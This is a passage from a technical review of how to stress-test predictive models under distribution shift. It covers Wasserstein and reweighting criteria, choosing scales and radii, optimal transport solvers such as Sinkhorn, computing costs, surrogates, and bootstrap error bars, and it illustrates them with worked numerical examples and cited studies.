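That calculation only moves points. The criterion of Blanchet and colleagues also lets the tester give some rows more weight, which represents a group becoming more common. If row $i$ moves from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ and its weight changes from 1 to $w_i$, where the weights must still average 1, the cost of the perturbation is

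$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Bigl[c_{\text{move}}\,w_i\,\|x_i'-x_i\|^2+c_{\text{weight}}\,(w_i\log w_i-w_i+1)\Bigr].$$

The first term is the transport cost and the second is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The criterion is the lowest cost at which the weighted average loss reaches the chosen level $r$. An infinite $c_{\text{weight}}$ allows only movement, and an infinite $c_{\text{move}}$ allows only reweighting. The tester can choose a different measure for the second term.

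The criterion has a dual of its own. For an error rate, if $d_i$ is row $i$'s distance to the boundary (zero for a row that the model already misclassifies), the dual is

$$\max_{h\ge0}\left\{hr-c_{\text{weight}}\log\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\exp\left(\frac{\max(h-c_{\text{move}}d_i^2,\,0)}{c_{\text{weight}}}\right)\right]\right\}.$$

Once the distances are available, this is a search over one number.

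With the same ten points, $c_{\text{move}}=1$, $c_{\text{weight}}=0.25$ and a target error rate of 30%, reweighting alone can't reach the target because the model classifies every point correctly. The smallest shift that reaches it by only moving points has size 0.021. Combining moving and reweighting reduces this to 0.0144. The combined shift moves only the two nearest points and raises their weights from 10% each to 15.9% and 14.1%, while the other eight fall to 8.75% each. Testing the two kinds of shift separately can therefore overestimate the shift needed to make a model fail.

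Blanchet and colleagues compared three ways of training a small neural network to predict income, using census survey data from 2,000 Californians for training and 2,000 for evaluation. Adversarial training, which uses moved data points, gave the most stable model when the test penalized movement lightly. Tilted training, which gives more influence to rows with high losses, did better when the test penalized reweighting lightly. Ordinary training gave the least stable model. The pattern was similar for predicting public health insurance and for predicting deaths among 6,882 COVID-19 patients in Brazil. Because the ranking of two models can depend on the two penalties, a tester should try several settings before choosing between models.

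Blanchet and colleagues set the level of harm in the income comparison at a cross-entropy of 3.0, which is extreme. A coin toss scores 0.69, while a model that scores 3.0 typically gives the true answer a probability of about 5%. A user would abandon the model long before that, and the ranking might be different at a tolerable level of harm.

They also measured the stability of each input by shifting only that input and looking for the smallest shift that raised the error rate to 40%. On the income data, a neural network and a logistic regression had similar accuracy (82% and 83%), but the network was more sensitive. On the insurance data the network was less sensitive, perhaps partly because it was more accurate to begin with. It was 71% accurate, so it needed 11 more points of error to reach the threshold, while the logistic regression, at 67%, needed only 7. Comparing the models at the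 same increase in error would separate sensitivity to shifts from low initial accuracy.

In both tasks, the indicator for "American Indian" was among the most sensitive inputs. Accuracy by race supported this warning, since the income network was 72% accurate for the racial group it served worst and 82% accurate overall. Adversarial training that perturbed only this indicator improved accuracy for the worst-served group more than perturbing all the racial indicators did. This is good evidence that the criterion can identify a problem worth fixing, even though a yes-or-no indicator can't really change by a fraction.

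### Starting from the output

Pesenti's *Reverse Sensitivity Analysis for Risk Modelling* applies the stress to the model's output. The analyst specifies a change in the output, such as a higher mean loss or a higher expected shortfall, and finds the closest output distribution with that change. Each simulated scenario is then weighted by the new density at its output divided by the old one. The reweighted scenarios show which inputs would accompany the bad output.

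Suppose the output is $Y=0.8X_1+0.6X_2$, where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent and standard normal. Raising the mean of $Y$ by 0.5 assigns a weight of 2.40 to a scenario where $Y=2$ and 0.32 to one where $Y=-2$. The mean of $X_1$ rises by 0.4 and that of $X_2$ by 0.3, so $X_1$ is the more important input to watch.

The method keeps the output's distribution as close as possible to the original, whereas Blanchet and colleagues keep the inputs close. It suits a risk manager who has thousands of simulated scenarios and wants to know what a bad year would look like. But like any reweighting, it would miss a small input change that causes failure if none of the scenarios includes it.

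### Choosing the scale of each input

The result of either search depends on the units of the inputs. Suppose a loan applicant would cross the decision boundary if her age changed by 5 years or her income by 2,000 dollars. If the data record income in dollars, the squared distance is 25 for the age change and 4,000,000 for the income change, so the search changes her age. If they record income in thousands of dollars, the squared distance for the income change is 4, so the search changes her income instead. The model's apparent weak point therefore depends on how the data are recorded.

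Dividing each input by its standard deviation removes the units, but it also makes switching a rare category count as a larger move. An indicator that is 1 for 1% of people has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so switching it from 0 to 1 is a move of 1 unit before scaling and 10 units after. The tester should therefore check whether a sensitive indicator, like the one in the income study, stays sensitive under another reasonable scale.

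A better scale reflects how easily each input could change in the situation the tester has in mind. If a sensor drifts by half a degree in a typical year while another input moves by 10 units, each of those changes can count as a distance of 1. Inputs that can't change get infinite weight. When inputs are strongly correlated, the tester can also assign a larger distance to moves that break the correlation. For two standardised inputs with a correlation of 0.9, the squared Mahalanobis distance, which divides by the covariance, is 1.05 for raising both by 1 and 20 for raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1.

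*Loss-aware distributionally robust optimization via trainable optimal transport ambiguity sets* (2025) learns the shape of the ball through training and applies the method to problems including portfolio choice. This suits someone who wants a less cautious decision. It would be risky in a robustness test, because a transport cost tuned to the model's loss could assign high costs to damaging moves and make a fragile model look robust.

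### Choosing the radius

Within a $W_2$ ball of radius $\rho$, no input's mean can change by more than $\rho$ in the units of the distance. *Error-Controlled Borrowing from External Data Using Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) derives the corresponding limit for $W_1$, which averages distances without squaring them, and shows that the rate of a yes-or-no outcome can also change by at most $\rho$. An expert who can't judge a Wasserstein radius may be able to say that mean heart rate won't change by more than 6 beats per minute. This gives a minimum radius, because a smaller ball couldn't contain a shift of that size.

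Statisticians often derive the radius from the sample size, so that the ball contains the true distribution with a chosen probability. But sample size can't be used to predict how much next year's population will differ from the present one. In February 2020, a purely statistical rule would have given a hospital with a million records a tiny radius, just before the pandemic changed its patient population. *Regret-Optimal Wasserstein-Robust Linear Regression* (2026) starts with a radius that allows for a shift, then enlarges it slightly to account for sampling error.

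Past shifts are a more relevant guide. A hospital can measure the distance between successive years of its own data, or between its data and another hospital's, and use the largest as the radius. But the worst shift at that distance will usually do more damage than the real one did. The two groups of five heart rates in the first section were 5 beats apart, and going from one to the other raised the alert rate from 20% to 40%. The worst shift of the same size raises it to 55%, because it moves only the patients just below the threshold. A useful plot shows the worst-case loss against the radius, with each past shift marked on the horizontal axis and labeled with the damage it did.

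### Are the worst cases plausible?

The worst shift puts data points exactly where the model fails. A natural change in the population would do this only by coincidence, because it doesn't depend on where the model's decision boundary is. An attacker who can manipulate the inputs could do it deliberately, so the worst case is the right one to test when the concern is security.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, choosing a model by its worst-case accuracy would have meant choosing a less accurate one for a natural shift. Under AutoAttack, their best robust network was 57.7% accurate, while an ordinarily trained network was 0.2% accurate. On CIFAR-10.1, a separate set of photographs with a natural shift, the ordinary network was the most accurate of all, at 87.1%, compared with 82.6% for the robust one. On pictures with noise, blur and similar corruptions, the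 robust network was slightly ahead, at 83.2% to 81.9%. *Noise Tolerance of Distributionally Robust Learning* (Dakhmouche et al., 2026) reports that Wasserstein robust training does not improve robustness in regression when the regression function is not convex or Lipschitz (limited in how fast it can change).

One remedy is to add constraints to the ball. In an example from finance, Bartl and colleagues look for the worst distribution of a share price while holding its mean fixed. Fixing the input's mean changes the slope in the first-order formula from the root mean square of the gradients to their standard deviation. For the five prediction errors above, this reduces the slope from 6.63 to 2.83, so more than half of the sensitivity came from a change in the mean. Monteiro and Loubes propose raising the debt-to-income ratio in a credit model while limiting the total Wasserstein distance,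 which combines a stated change with a ball.

Another remedy is to ignore the rarest failures. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* describes probabilistically robust learning, which discards a chosen fraction of the worst perturbations and takes the maximum over the rest. The result then depends less on a few unusual inputs, but the user has to accept that the model may fail on them.

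The tester can also restrict the search to shifts with a particular structure. *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025) learns a transport map from a continuous distribution and uses it to generate damaging examples, with experiments on synthetic data and images. *Generative models for decision-making under distributional shift* (2026) recommends the same approach for stress tests because it produces both a worst-case number and a sample that people can inspect. For example, a doctor can judge whether 50 generated patients are plausible better than anyone can judge whether a Wasserstein radius is.

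A Gaussian mixture gives the shift a simpler structure. It describes the population as several groups, each with a normal distribution, and the search changes the groups instead of individual rows. The Bures-Wasserstein distance measures how far one normal distribution is from another:

$$d^2=\|m_1-m_2\|^2+\operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\bigl(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2}\bigr)^{1/2}\right),$$

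where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the means and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ the covariance matrices. With one input, this is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. Suppose 70% of patients have a mean heart rate of 72 with a standard deviation of 8, and 30% have a mean of 95 with a standard deviation of 10. Changing the second group's mean to 98 and its standard deviation to 12 costs $0.3\,(3^2+2^2)=3.9$, a distance of about 2. The share of all patients above 110 beats rises from 2.0% to 4.8%, and the heart rates still have a smooth distribution with no cluster at the threshold.

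Dey and Mehrotra (2026), in *Robust Chance-Constrained Optimization using a Continuous Parameter Space Wasserstein-2 Ambiguity Set*, search for the worst mixture within a radius. They apply this to scheduling electric-vehicle charging, where a plan must meet demand with a chosen probability, so their results are evidence about robust decisions, not about testing classifiers. They compare a search that can change only the weights of a fixed list of groups with one that can also change the groups' means and covariances.

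| Target probability | Achieved with fixed groups | Achieved when means could vary by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 92.8–94.9% | 95.9–97.7% |
| 97% | 94.1–95.3% | 96.8–98.5% |
| 99% | 95.6–96.0% | 98.1–99.2% |

With fixed groups, the plans missed every target on new data, even when Dey and Mehrotra raised the radius from at most 0.01 to 5 and 10. A larger radius can't help if the search can't represent the shift that matters. Letting the groups move raised the cost of the plans by 2.4% to 5%, and the computation took about 5 to 24 hours. Meeting the 99% target also required the largest radius tried with moving groups, 0.01. When the means could vary by only 5%, the plans missed that target at every radius, so the limit on the groups' movement mattered as well as the radius.

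## How much data and computing the test needs

Testing a stated change usually takes far less computing than searching over mixtures, which can take a day. The tester has to find the perturbed distribution, run the model on it, and collect enough rows to trust the answer. These steps are quick with a fast classifier, but if the model is a simulator that takes an hour per run, the number of runs needed limits which tests are possible.

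### Finding the perturbed distribution

Shifting a mean requires averaging a column and adding a constant to each value. Monteiro and Loubes give the running time as order $nk$ for $n$ rows and $k$ shifted inputs. An exact quantile shift needs one sort, which takes about $n\log_2 n$ comparisons, or 130,000 for the 9,769 test records from Adult. Smoothing also requires a polynomial solver, but its running time hardly depends on the number of rows because it handles only a few coefficients per piece.

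None of these steps requires solving a transport problem, because the projection's formula gives every row's new position and $W_2$ is the root mean square of the distances the rows moved. The tester needs a general transport solver only to compare two datasets whose rows have no natural pairing, such as hospital admissions from two successive years when choosing a radius.

With one input, sorting finds the pairing. With several inputs there is no order to sort by, and the computer has to choose how much mass $\pi_{ij}$ to send from each row $i$ to each row $j$:

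$$\min_{\pi\ge0}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_j\pi_{ij}=a_i,\ \ \sum_i\pi_{ij}=b_j.$$

$C_{ij}$ is the squared distance between rows $i$ and $j$, and $a_i$ and $b_j$ are their weights. Two datasets of 9,769 rows each give about 95 million unknowns. *cuRegOT* (Qiu, 2026) reports that standard linear-programming solvers need on the order of $n^3\log n$ operations for two datasets of $n$ rows each.

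| Task | Growth | Rough count for 9,769 rows |
|---|---|---|
| Shift one mean | $n$ | 10 thousand |
| Sort one input | $n\log n$ | 130 thousand |
| One Sinkhorn iteration | $n^2$ | 200 million |
| Sliced distance, 37 inputs, 500 directions | $500\,n(37+\log n)$ | 250 million per dataset |
| Exact transport | $n^3\log n$ | 12 trillion |

The counts leave out constant factors, so only the large differences mean anything. (Sinkhorn iterations and sliced distances are approximations, explained below.)

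If one of the distributions is continuous, no known method computes the exact Wasserstein distance efficiently in general, so computing time can grow faster than cubically. Suppose $P$ is uniform on a high-dimensional cube and $Q$ consists of two points. The optimal transport plan cuts the cube with a flat plane and sends each side to one of the points. Placing the cut requires the volume on one side of it, and computing such volumes exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a knapsack problem. Computing the exact distance is also #P-hard, even with only two points in $Q$. Testers avoid this problem by drawing a sample from $P$, which introduces sampling error.

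Solvers for matching two samples have improved quickly. The classical exact method, the network simplex, starts from a valid plan and keeps replacing one route with a better one. Li and Yamashita (2025), in *Block Coordinate Descent Network Simplex Methods for Optimal Transport*, work on one block of the unknowns at a time and report the same accuracy at up to tens of times the speed. *Inexact Bregman Sparse Newton Method for Efficient Optimal Transport* (2026) compares the classical network simplex with a new approximate solver. The new solver was faster on all three problems that matched 4,096 points with 1,024, but the network simplex was faster on several problems with samples of similar size.

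Graphics processors have made it possible to solve larger problems. Xu and Ma (2026), in *GPU-Accelerated Bregman Douglas–Rachford Splitting for Discrete Optimal Transport*, solved problems with 65,536 points on each side, or 4.3 billion unknowns, on a processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The full Adult dataset, with 48,842 records, would fit. Xu and Ma acknowledge that nobody fully understands when their iteration converges, and they cite a small problem on which it fails to converge from one starting point. Their program stops only when the plan nearly meets the constraints and its objective value nearly equals a lower bound from the dual, so the result of a completed run has passed both checks. A tester with millions of rows still has to use a subsample or an approximation.

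### Sinkhorn iterations

The most common approximation adds an entropy term to the cost, which rewards plans that spread mass over many routes:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_{i,j}C_{ij}\,\pi_{ij}+\varepsilon\sum_{i,j}\pi_{ij}(\log\pi_{ij}-1),$$

with the same constraints as before. The best plan now has the form $\pi_{ij}=u_iK_{ij}v_j$, where $K_{ij}=e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds the scaling factors $u$ and $v$ as follows.

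1. Compute $K$ and set every $v_j$ to 1.
2. Set $u_i=a_i/\sum_jK_{ij}v_j$, which gives every row of the plan its correct total.
3. Set $v_j=b_j/\sum_iK_{ij}u_i$, which corrects the column totals but disturbs the row totals a little.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are close enough.

Suppose 50% of patients smoke in one hospital and 75% in another, with smoking coded as 0 or 1. The optimal plan turns 25% of the patients into smokers, at a squared distance of 0.25. With $\varepsilon=1$, the first round gives row totals of 38% and 62% instead of 50% each, and the second gives 48% and 52%. The plan converges to 29.3% of patients starting to smoke and 4.3% quitting. Its squared distance is 0.337, about a third too high, because the entropy term favors plans that move patients in both directions.

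At $\varepsilon=0.1$ the error in this example is negligible, but with a small $\varepsilon$ the iterations usually converge more slowly, and $K$ can contain numbers too small for the computer to represent. At a squared distance of 1 and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the entry is $e^{-1000}$, which double-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Working with logarithms prevents this rounding but doesn't speed up convergence. To speed it up, Qiu's solver adds second-order steps, which use the curvature of the dual problem, and runs Sinkhorn iterations on the graphics processor while the main processor prepares the next second-order step.

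A tester can lower $\varepsilon$ until the distance stops changing. Using the plan to move rows is riskier. A common shortcut moves each row to the average of its destinations, but the entropy term spreads those destinations out, so the averages lie too close to the middle of the data. The moved dataset is then less varied than the target dataset, and a model may look stable because the extreme inputs are gone.

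### Sliced distances

The sliced Wasserstein distance avoids a hard high-dimensional problem by solving many easy one-dimensional ones. The computer draws a random direction, projects every row of both datasets onto it, sorts the two lists of projections and averages the squared gaps between paired values. It repeats this for a few hundred directions, averages the results and takes the square root.

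Slicing can detect a change in dependence. In the earlier example of two distributions that differ only in how their columns pair up, the sliced distance is 0.43, while the true distance is 1. The gap grows as inputs are added. If every row moves by a distance $s$ in the same direction, $W_2$ equals $s$, but the sliced distance is only $s/\sqrt d$ with $d$ inputs. With 37 inputs, a shift of 1 gives a sliced distance of 0.16, so a radius chosen for one distance can't be reused for the other.

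Each direction also pairs the rows differently, so the method produces a distance but no single map. A tester can therefore use it to compare datasets but not to build a perturbed one.

### Counting the model runs

Monteiro and Loubes used 21 intensities per input, so testing one input on 9,769 rows takes $21\times 9{,}769=205{,}149$ predictions. A classifier that makes 100,000 predictions a second would finish one input in about two seconds and all 37 in a little over a minute. A simulator that needs an hour per run would take about 23 years for one input. Monteiro and Loubes give the overall complexity of their method as order $nk$, but this excludes the model's own running time, which they list separately. When the model is slow, its running time makes up most of the total.

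Some tests need many more predictions. Changing two inputs together over a 21 by 21 grid of intensities takes 4.3 million, and importance measures can take even more. For the river model, Il Idrissi and colleagues estimated the Shapley effects with 1,000 outer and 100 inner samples for each subset of the six inputs. Excluding the empty and full subsets leaves 62, so each intensity takes 6.2 million runs. This is feasible for a one-line formula, but a simulation that takes an hour per run would need about 700 years. For the fire data, they used a nearest-neighbour estimate, which needs one set of predictions on the existing rows.

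An exact quantile shift requires fewer new model runs than a mean shift. When the median of the uniform input rises from 5 to 6, only 10% of the rows move. With 1,000 rows, the tester needs 100 new runs, because the model's outputs on the other 900 are already known. Smoothing moves nearly every row, so the tester has to rerun the model on nearly all of them.

### Reusing old runs

Reweighting needs no new model runs because each row keeps its inputs and therefore its output. Moving a row changes its inputs, so the model has to be run on the new values.

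In the hydraulic study by Sueur and colleagues, the same 1,000 runs served for all 900 perturbations, whereas moving the points would have taken 900,000 runs. They estimate the perturbed distribution of the output $y$ by

$$\hat F_\delta(t)=\frac{\sum_nL_n\,\mathbf 1\{y_n\le t\}}{\sum_nL_n},$$

where $L_n$ is the ratio of the new input density to the old one in run $n$, and they read the perturbed quantile off this curve.

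The reweighted old runs become less informative as the shift grows, because a few of them take most of the weight. For a normal input whose mean rises by $\delta$ standard deviations, $n$ weighted runs are equivalent to roughly $ne^{-\delta^2}$ ordinary runs. A thousand weighted runs are therefore equivalent to about 779 ordinary runs when the mean rises by half a standard deviation, 368 when it rises by one and 18 when it rises by two.

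Gauchy and colleagues stop increasing the perturbation when fewer than 10 outputs lie beyond the perturbed quantile. In their reactor study, with 1,000 runs, this rule limited the rise in the 95% quantile of peak temperature to 4%. Perturbing one of the two most influential inputs raised the quantile almost to that limit, so the study does not show how much further a larger perturbation would have raised the temperature. When the code takes little computing time, they recommend drawing new inputs from the perturbed distribution and running it again, which removes the limit.

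### What a surrogate saves and risks

If the test needs outputs at perturbed inputs and the simulator is slow, a surrogate trained to approximate the simulator can make this practical. An engineer might run the simulator 1,000 times to generate training data, which would take 20 hours on 50 machines if each run takes an hour. The surrogate could then evaluate all 205,149 inputs in seconds.

As with the river surrogate, the risk is that the surrogate has learned the original distribution while the test uses another. The training runs should therefore cover the widest range that the test will use, including values that the original distribution never produces. Even a surrogate that explains 99.5% of the variance, as the river one did, has a typical error of about 7% of the output's standard deviation ($\sqrt{0.005}\approx 0.07$), which could hide the effect of a small shift if the errors have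 the same sign.

A few extra simulations can also correct the surrogate's average. Let $s$ be the surrogate and $f$ the simulator. The engineer runs both on $m$ randomly chosen moved rows and estimates the mean output as

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^ns(x_i')+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m\bigl(f(x_j')-s(x_j')\bigr).$$

The first term uses all the moved rows, and the second removes the surrogate's average error. If the standard deviation of the errors is 7% of the output's, 100 simulations estimate the correction to within about 0.7% of the output's standard deviation. Larger errors on the moved rows appear directly in the differences, unless they are so rare that none of the 100 rows has one. The correction works for a mean or a share of positive predictions, but not for a maximum.

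### Sampling error in a quantile

A dataset gives only an estimate of each quantile. For a large sample, the standard error of the quantile at level $\alpha$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{g(q_\alpha)}\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n}},$$

where $g(q_\alpha)$ is the density at the quantile. For the 80% quantile of a standard normal input, the density is 0.28, so 1,000 rows give an error of $\sqrt{0.16/1000}/0.28\approx 0.045$. A tester who shifts that quantile by 0.05 is testing a change about as large as the uncertainty in where the quantile was to begin with.

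The density in the denominator makes extreme quantiles unreliable. The table compares the normal input with a heavy-tailed one, in which the share of values above $x$ is $1/x^3$ for $x\ge 1$. Both have 1,000 rows.

| Level | Normal quantile | Standard error | Heavy-tailed quantile | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.040 | 1.26 | 0.013 |
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.045 | 1.71 | 0.036 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 0.12 | 4.64 | 0.49 |
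| 99.9% | 3.09 | 0.30 | 10 | 3.3 |

Only about one row lies beyond the 99.9% quantile, so even the standard error is a guess. Incomes, insurance claims and river flows tend to look more like the heavy-tailed column.

A sample maximum is worse, because it tends to rise as the sample grows. Il Idrissi and colleagues compared the highest water level in 100,000 perturbed simulations with the highest in 200,000 original ones. The larger sample tends to raise the original distribution's maximum, so the rise they found at wide ranges is, if anything, understated. Still, comparisons of maxima should use equal sample sizes.

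### Distances in many dimensions

Estimating a Wasserstein distance between joint distributions takes far more data than estimating a quantile. With $d > 4$ inputs, the $W_2$ distance between a sample of $n$ rows and the population it came from typically shrinks only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$. With 10 inputs, halving that distance takes $2^{10}=1{,}024$ times as many rows.

When data have many dimensions, the Wasserstein distance between a sample and the distribution it came from shrinks slowly as the sample grows, because the points are spread thinly. If 1,000 points share a 10-dimensional cube equally, each represents a cell half as wide as the cube. With a million points, each cell is still a quarter as wide. Transport has to spread each point's mass over its cell, and that movement counts as distance even though the distribution has not shifted. The distance shrinks faster when the data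 lie close to a surface with fewer dimensions, because the rate then depends on the dimension of the surface.

A hospital that measures the distance between two years of admissions will therefore find a sizeable distance even if its population has not changed. It can estimate the distance to expect without a shift by pooling the two years, splitting the rows at random into groups of the original sizes, and measuring the distance between the groups. Only a distance clearly above this floor is evidence of a shift. Sliced distances have a lower floor because each slice is one-dimensional.

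The slow rate does not apply to most of the test for a stated change. A mean shift depends on the mean of one column, and a quantile shift depends on that column's quantile function. When several columns are constrained, each can still be solved separately because the projection keeps the copula. The share of positive predictions on the moved rows is an average, so its error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$ however many inputs the model has, at least when small errors in the map cause only small changes in that share. The slow rate still applies to choosing a radius from joint data and to any guarantee that a ball around the sample contains the true population.

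The consistency theorem of Monteiro and Loubes covers constraints on averages of continuous functions, but not on quantiles, for inputs in a closed and bounded region. If the sample distribution converges to the population distribution, the sample's projection converges to the population's projection, provided that projection is unique. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so a tester with 1,000 rows can't use it to judge whether that is enough.

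It also doesn't guarantee that a classifier's output converges, because the output jumps at the decision boundary. For example, suppose the tester of the earlier tree, which splits at 12.5 years of education, asks for a mean exactly 0.5 above the true one. The sample mean will be slightly too high or too low, so the shift will be just under or just over 0.5. However much data the tester collects, everyone with 12 years of education will cross the split in about half of all samples, and nobody will in the rest.

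### Putting error bars on the result

The same rows appear before and after the shift, which makes the change easier to estimate than either level. Take the earlier example in which 9% of predictions change and the positive share rises from 49% to 52%. With 1,000 rows the standard error of the rise is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.09-0.03^2}{1000}}\approx 0.94\text{ percentage points},$$

whereas two separate samples of 1,000 would give 2.2 points, and a rise of 3 points would be hard to tell from noise.

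This formula treats the map as fixed, but the map comes from the same data. Monteiro and Loubes also ignore this in an example that uses one multiplier for both the sample and the population. The bootstrap, which imitates new samples by drawing from the existing one, can include the uncertainty this adds to the estimate.

1. Draw $n$ rows at random with replacement. Draw whole rows, so that the inputs stay together, and if patients have several rows each, draw patients.
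2. Repeat the projection on the new sample, including any smoothing. A target in absolute terms, such as a median wage of 1,800 dollars, stays the same. A target that depends on the data, such as "10% below the current median", has to be recomputed.
3. Run the model, without retraining it, on the sample at intensity 0 and at the intensity of interest.
4. Record the change in the quantity of interest.
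5. Repeat all this a few hundred times, and take the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the recorded changes as an approximate 95% interval.

Repeating the projection on each resample can change the standard error considerably. Suppose an input is standard normal, the model raises an alert when the input exceeds 1, and the tester raises the mean to 0.2. The alert rate rises by 5.3 percentage points. With 1,000 rows, resampling with the map held fixed gives a standard error of about 0.7 points. Recomputing the shift for each resample gives about 1.0, because the sample mean varies and so does the shift needed to bring it to 0.2. If the scenario is instead that every value rises by 0.2, the map is fixed and 0.7 is correct.

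Five hundred repetitions of the full Adult test for one input take about 100 million predictions, or 17 minutes at the speed assumed above. For a slow simulator, the tester can store the output for each row before and after the move and resample those pairs. This needs no further runs but leaves out the uncertainty in the map. Reweighted runs are easier to resample because the computer can recalculate the weights for every bootstrap sample without new simulations. Sueur and colleagues also resampled their runs, by leaving out one at a time, because the formula for the error requires the output's density at the quantile, which they didn't know.

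The bootstrap fails for a maximum because about 63% of bootstrap samples contain the largest original value and none contains anything larger. The resulting interval therefore gives almost no information about more extreme values. It also doesn't account for errors that more rows wouldn't fix, such as a badly chosen polynomial degree.

A change can exceed its sampling error and still be too small to matter, or fall within it and still be dangerous, so the tester should compare the whole interval with the limit set beforehand. For the ward with a limit of 40%, an estimate of 37% with an interval from 33% to 41% is not a pass, because the interval extends above the limit. More rows might narrow the interval enough to decide.
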